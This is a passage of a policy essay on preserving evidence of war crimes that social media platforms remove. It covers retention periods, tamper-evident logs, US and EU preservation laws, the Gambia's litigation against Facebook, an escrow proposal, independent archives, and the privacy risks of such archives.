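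A default retention period of about ten years for archived files, which a court could extend, would fit the Stockholm trials. Swedish police arrested Haisam Omar Sakhanh almost four years after the films of the Idlib executions went online, and in the case of the Jordanian pilot, more than ten years passed between the film and the conviction. In *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* (Just Security, June 2023), Koenig contrasts cases that take years or decades with companies' traditional 90-day holds.

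A hash of each file reveals tampering only if nobody can replace the hash as well. To stop a dishonest archivist from doing so, the archive also needs a log whose entries depend on one another. In one common design, each entry n records a file's hash, the time, and who stored or opened it, and the archive computes

h(n) = H(h(n−1) + entry n)

where H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two strings of text. Changing entry 40 changes h(40) and every value after it. If the archive sends its latest value to several outsiders each day, for instance a court and a university, a forger would have to alter their records as well. The log reveals a missing file but cannot bring it back, which is a reason to keep copies in more than one country.

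### The comparison with child abuse reports

Archives already exist for evidence of terrorism, child abuse and antiquities trafficking. They differ in who submits the material, who holds it, who can see it and whether the law requires companies to keep it. *Digital Lockers*, a 2021 report by Koenig's team, describes how platforms could change from "accidental and unstable archives" into vaults for investigators.

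The US system for child abuse images is the most developed example of compulsory preservation. When a company reports apparent abuse images to the national reporting centre, as the law requires, its report counts as a request to preserve the contents. The preservation period used to be 90 days, which Thorn, an organisation that works against the sexual exploitation of children, considered extremely short for a report to pass from the company through the national centre to the police. In May 2024, the U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* lengthened the period to one year and allowed companies to keep the material longer to combat child exploitation. The one-year period still stood in late 2025, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*.

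Companies must store the files to a recognised cybersecurity standard. A large platform that knowingly fails to report risks a fine of up to $850,000, and up to $1 million for a repeat failure. The law does not require companies to search for such images, as PolicyRisk notes. Hardly anyone thinks the public should see this material, yet the law makes companies keep it, which shows that a file can be preserved without being published.

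The preservation system for child abuse images works partly because the image itself is usually the crime. A reviewer who sees footage of a killing often cannot tell whether it broke the law of war, which may depend on whether the dead man was a prisoner. The state also normally wants to catch child abusers, but in a war it may be the perpetrator. For that reason, the Majalla essay proposes that human rights and humanitarian organisations should be able to request preservation until a court can intervene. The one-year preservation period would also be far too short for war footage. The duty to preserve applies even to mistaken reports, so it would have covered the photographs that Mark, the father in San Francisco, took for his son's doctor.

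### Six months in the EU, unpublished terms at Meta

Article 6 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires platforms to preserve terrorist content for six months after removing it under the regulation. They must also keep related data that would otherwise disappear with the post, which can include the poster's identity, log-in times and internet address. Prosecutors in Sakhanh's case used similar information. The preserved material may be used only for complaints and legal review of the removal, and to prevent and prosecute terrorist offences. Platforms that don't comply can face penalties.

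An authority or court can extend the six-month period only for legal review that is already under way. Police investigating a crime must therefore obtain their own copy before it ends. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that people who might seek a remedy face practical obstacles and have limited incentive to try, so extensions are probably rare.

Article 6 of the EU's terrorist content regulation does not list the investigation of war crimes among the purposes for which platforms must preserve removed content. Footage of a militia's massacre might qualify if the killing also counts as terrorism, but footage of a government air strike would be hard to fit in. The duty also excludes content that a platform removes purely under its own rules. According to EU Monitor, the European Commission knew of at least 349 removal orders from six member states by the end of 2023. Platforms' own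 measures under the regulation account for further removals, but Facebook alone made 26,177 removals for violent and graphic content in the EU in six months of 2025. The regulation does not treat journalism as terrorist content, so if a platform removed a news report after mistaking it for propaganda, it might argue on a narrow reading of Article 6 that it had no duty to preserve the report.

For most documentation, preservation depends on what each company chooses to do. The Oversight Board (2022) urged Meta to prioritize an earlier recommendation for a policy on collecting, preserving and sharing possible evidence of violations of international law. In its 2023 decision on the Armenian prisoners, the Board asked Meta to publish a protocol explaining what starts and ends preservation, how long Meta keeps the data, how courts and international investigators can request it, and what protects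 users' privacy and right to due process.

Meta agreed in part. In *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (August 2023), it committed to "a consistent approach" to retaining possible evidence of atrocities, which would take account of requests from international courts and investigators. It was finalising a way to keep such material longer than usual, and offered the Board a confidential briefing. Citing security, legal and privacy concerns, it committed only to assessing whether to publish the protocol. The response gives no retention period, criteria or procedure for applicants.

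Meta also suggested that its ordinary retention period may often give investigators enough time. In the Al-Shifa case, it said this period was one year for posts that break its rules, which would have been too short for Sakhanh's prosecutors. Relying on requests also fails when a filter blocks a video before anyone sees it, because nobody knows to request it. Legal concerns may justify withholding how Meta selects material, since perpetrators could exploit the criteria, but they hardly justify withholding how long Meta keeps the material or where prosecutors should send requests.

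### The Gambia's request to Facebook

Outsiders may be unable to obtain evidence even when a platform has kept it. In August 2018, Facebook removed pages and accounts tied to Myanmar's military that had almost 12 million followers combined. It removed hundreds more that autumn and winter, some with harmless titles such as "Let's Laugh Casually". Facebook preserved the contents partly at the request of the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions.

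In June 2020 The Gambia asked a US court to order Facebook to hand over the material, using a law that lets US courts obtain evidence for foreign and international tribunals. Facebook replied that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbade it to disclose users' communications. Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui ruled mostly for The Gambia in September 2021, reasoning that the Act permits disclosure of deleted data. He wrote that refusing would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide". The American Society of International Law also quotes his view that the Act badly needs an update.

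Facebook objected, and in December 2021 a district judge reversed the part of the order that covered private pages and messages. The Act protects communications that a provider stores "for purposes of backup protection". The Gambia argued that a copy cannot be a backup once the original is gone. In *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*, the judge held that a copy kept to prevent loss is a backup whether or not the original survives (Boasberg, 2021). Otherwise a company could strip users of legal protection by closing their accounts, and then give their messages to a government or anyone else.

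The Gambia asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that US law does not cover the officials who had posted the material. In March 2022 the judge refused and called the argument "unpersuasive", according to *Facebook Again Ducks Gambia's Bid To Access Deleted Posts* (Grande, 2022).

Facebook had agreed to give The Gambia the public posts and their metadata, and it had already given the IIMM about 1.5 million pages. According to WITNESS, the International Court of Justice gave the IIMM's reports "considerable evidential weight" in its genocide ruling. Facebook's preserved data may therefore have helped The Gambia indirectly, though the IIMM used many other sources. The private messages were evidently not essential to proving that the state was responsible. They could matter more in a trial of one officer, because orders are more likely to be sent in private messages than posted on public pages.

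The judge's worry about privacy was reasonable, since platforms also close the accounts of dissidents. But under his reading, a US company cannot give a perpetrator's private messages to an international court that asks through this route, even if the company wants to. The remedy is a narrow exception in the Act for serious international crimes, with a judge approving each request.

### The proposal for compulsory escrow

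In November 2025 Gribanova proposed adding an escrow duty to the EU's Digital Services Act. In escrow, a neutral party holds something until someone meets set conditions for its release. If a platform removed a post that showed or described a possible war crime, crime against humanity or genocide, the post would go automatically into cryptographically secure storage, whether the platform acted under its own rules or at a government's request. International tribunals, UN investigators, the ICC and national prosecutors of international crimes could apply for access, but a government that had asked for the removal could not. During a war, an independent UN body would decide which categories of material platforms must keep. Platforms that failed to comply would face the Act's fines.

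The proposal's best feature is that it denies a government access to material removed at its request, which prevents a perpetrator from using the archive to learn who filmed the crime. This works only if platforms record every removal request from a government, including informal ones. The government could also ask an ally to apply for access on its behalf.

Other parts of the proposal need more work. Automatic storage requires software to recognise a possible war crime, but a trigger based on place and date would avoid this. The proposal sets no retention period. Its list of who may apply leaves out defence lawyers, who may need footage that clears a client, and historians, although Gribanova argues for escrow partly for historians' benefit. Platforms might also break US law, as interpreted in the Gambia ruling, if they handed over private posts, so it would be easiest to start escrow with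 public posts. The Act would also have to state that the duty covers uploads from outside the EU.

| Arrangement | What triggers a copy | How long it lasts | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse law | A company's report | One year, or longer if the company chooses | Mainly police |
| EU Article 6 | A removal under the regulation | Six months | Complaint handlers, courts, and police investigating terrorism |
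| Meta's protocol | Unpublished, but Meta considers requests from international courts | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Escrow proposal | Removal of a post that shows or describes a possible international crime | Unspecified | Tribunals, UN investigators and prosecutors |
| Independent archives | An archivist's choice | As long as the archive survives | Whoever the archive approves |

### What independent archives do meanwhile

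Independent archives copy material before a platform removes it. Citizen journalists and technologists started Syrian Archive, the group behind Mnemonic, in Turkey in 2014, and it later worked with journalists, lawyers and ICC investigators, according to *Open-Source Justice*. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre also preserves evidence from the war and shares it with the authorities.

In 2018 Rohingya Vision, a Rohingya media organisation, and WITNESS founded a smaller archive, the Rohingya Genocide Archive, which has saved more than 600 videos from vetted sources. The archivists download each video with its metadata, compute a hash, and catalogue it with a record of where it came from. Because they know the language, the region and the events, they can describe clips that an outsider might misidentify. In 2020 they gave documentation to the IIMM. A court may find these carefully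 described videos more useful than a far larger collection that nobody has examined, but a small team cannot save most of what people post.

Another approach avoids platforms altogether. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities reaches 100,000 footage milestone* reports on a phone app that captures footage securely for use in investigations and trials. The footage goes from the app to an archive without passing through a content filter. But the witness must have installed the app beforehand, and perpetrators who film themselves to boast will not use it.

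An archive that copies from platforms misses whatever filters remove before it makes its copy, and it usually gets a converted file without the original metadata. Koenig also warns that holding and sharing the videos may raise copyright problems. An archive's choice of trusted sources shapes the record too. The Majalla essay describes the risk of repositories that reflect the preferences of Western backers. An archive that follows donors' interests could have rich coverage of Ukraine and little from Sudan.

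These groups also can't force a company to keep anything. Most international investigators can't either, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Mass Atrocities in the Digital Age*, which describes a joint project with the Human Rights Center and the International Bar Association. These investigators depend on help from the state where the company is based, and the evidence may disappear before that help arrives.

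### The argument for keeping a copy

The case for a duty to preserve rests on four premises.

1. Some of the posts that platforms remove will later help to establish who committed a crime.
2. Nobody can reliably pick out those posts at the time of removal.
3. A sealed copy does far less harm than a public post.
4. The harm that a sealed copy can still do is smaller than the expected loss from erasing it.

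If all four are true, a platform that removes posts from a war should keep copies of them. The Stockholm trials and the clips from El Fasher have shown that some posts matter later and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so most of the disagreement is about the harm a sealed copy can do.

People shown dying, naked or humiliated in a video did not agree to be in a database. Much of the injury comes from being watched, and sealing the file so that only a few investigators can open it greatly reduces that injury. Still, a survivor of sexual violence may want no copy to exist anywhere. An archive could let identifiable survivors ask for erasure, and refuse only when an investigator shows a specific need for the file. An archive should also copy only what platforms remove, not what owners take down themselves, because a protester may delete a video to protect the people in it.

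Data protection law also limits how long companies can keep removed material. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars them from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, with exceptions for legal claims and for archiving in the public interest. These exceptions allow an evidence archive, but not an unlimited one. The EU set a six-month retention period for removed terrorist content as a compromise between privacy and investigation. That period was defensible for terrorism cases that police are already pursuing, but it suits war crimes badly because those investigations often start years later.

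The most serious objection is that an archive holding war footage alongside account names and log-in records is also a list of witnesses, and a leak could get them killed. The archive should therefore encrypt the account records and keep them apart from the videos. It could split the key among five bodies in different countries so that any three can rebuild it. In the usual method, the key is the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each body holds one other point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so a government that seized two shares would learn nothing about the key. If three of the five bodies lost their shares, nobody could open the records again.

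Splitting the key protects against theft but not against a lawful order to all the custodians. A government could use its courts to demand files from a company within its borders, and sanctions could stop a custodian from helping a tribunal that the government opposes. YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian groups because of US sanctions over their work with the ICC. An archive under US jurisdiction might face the same obstacle if it worked with the court. Placing custodians in several countries reduces these risks but does not remove them, so the most sensitive account records may be safer if the archive erases them sooner than the videos.

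Storing removed content costs less than its volume suggests. At 20 megabytes each, the 25.5 million pieces of graphic violence that Facebook acted on in the first quarter of 2020 would take up 510 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping that much from every quarter for ten years would eventually cost about $4.9 million a year, or nearly $15 million with three copies. The staff who check requests, secure the files and defend them in court would add to that. Koenig suggests that social media companies and some large governments fund a permanent endowment at the outset. Small platforms would store less but have fewer people to do the legal work, so a shared archive would help them most.

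No preservation trigger catches everything. A rule based on territory misses clips that nothing links to the place, as does an auditor's pool of conflict posts. If the company also requires a classifier to mark a clip as possible evidence, the clip has to pass a second filter with much the same weaknesses as the one that removed it. These gaps are a reason to keep independent copies as well as an archive, but they do not weaken the case for archiving the many posts that a simple rule would catch.

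On balance, the arguments justify keeping removed public posts from war zones for a long but limited period. The case for keeping private messages is weaker because the intrusion is greater and the courts disagree about access.

### Preservation as an excuse for removal

A company that keeps a copy may find it easier to remove the post, because it can answer a complaint by pointing out that the evidence is safe. In the earlier example, a stored copy lowered the threshold for removal from 0.9 to 0.8. Critics can fairly reply that Bassim Razzo would have learned nothing about the strike on his house from a sealed archive.

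An evidence archive does give platforms an excuse to remove too much, but they would still have an incentive to do so without one. YouTube had no such archive to excuse its decision when it closed large numbers of Syrian channels in 2017. The company was able to restore many of the videos only because it had not erased the files. Successful appeals, audits and corrected training labels also depend on stored copies.

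An archive may make a platform more willing to remove posts. To limit this risk, the platform could set its removal threshold as if no archive existed, and count a wrongful removal as an error even when it had saved the file. It could also have reviewers check a random sample of the archive each month, publish the share of posts that had not broken its rules, and restore those posts.
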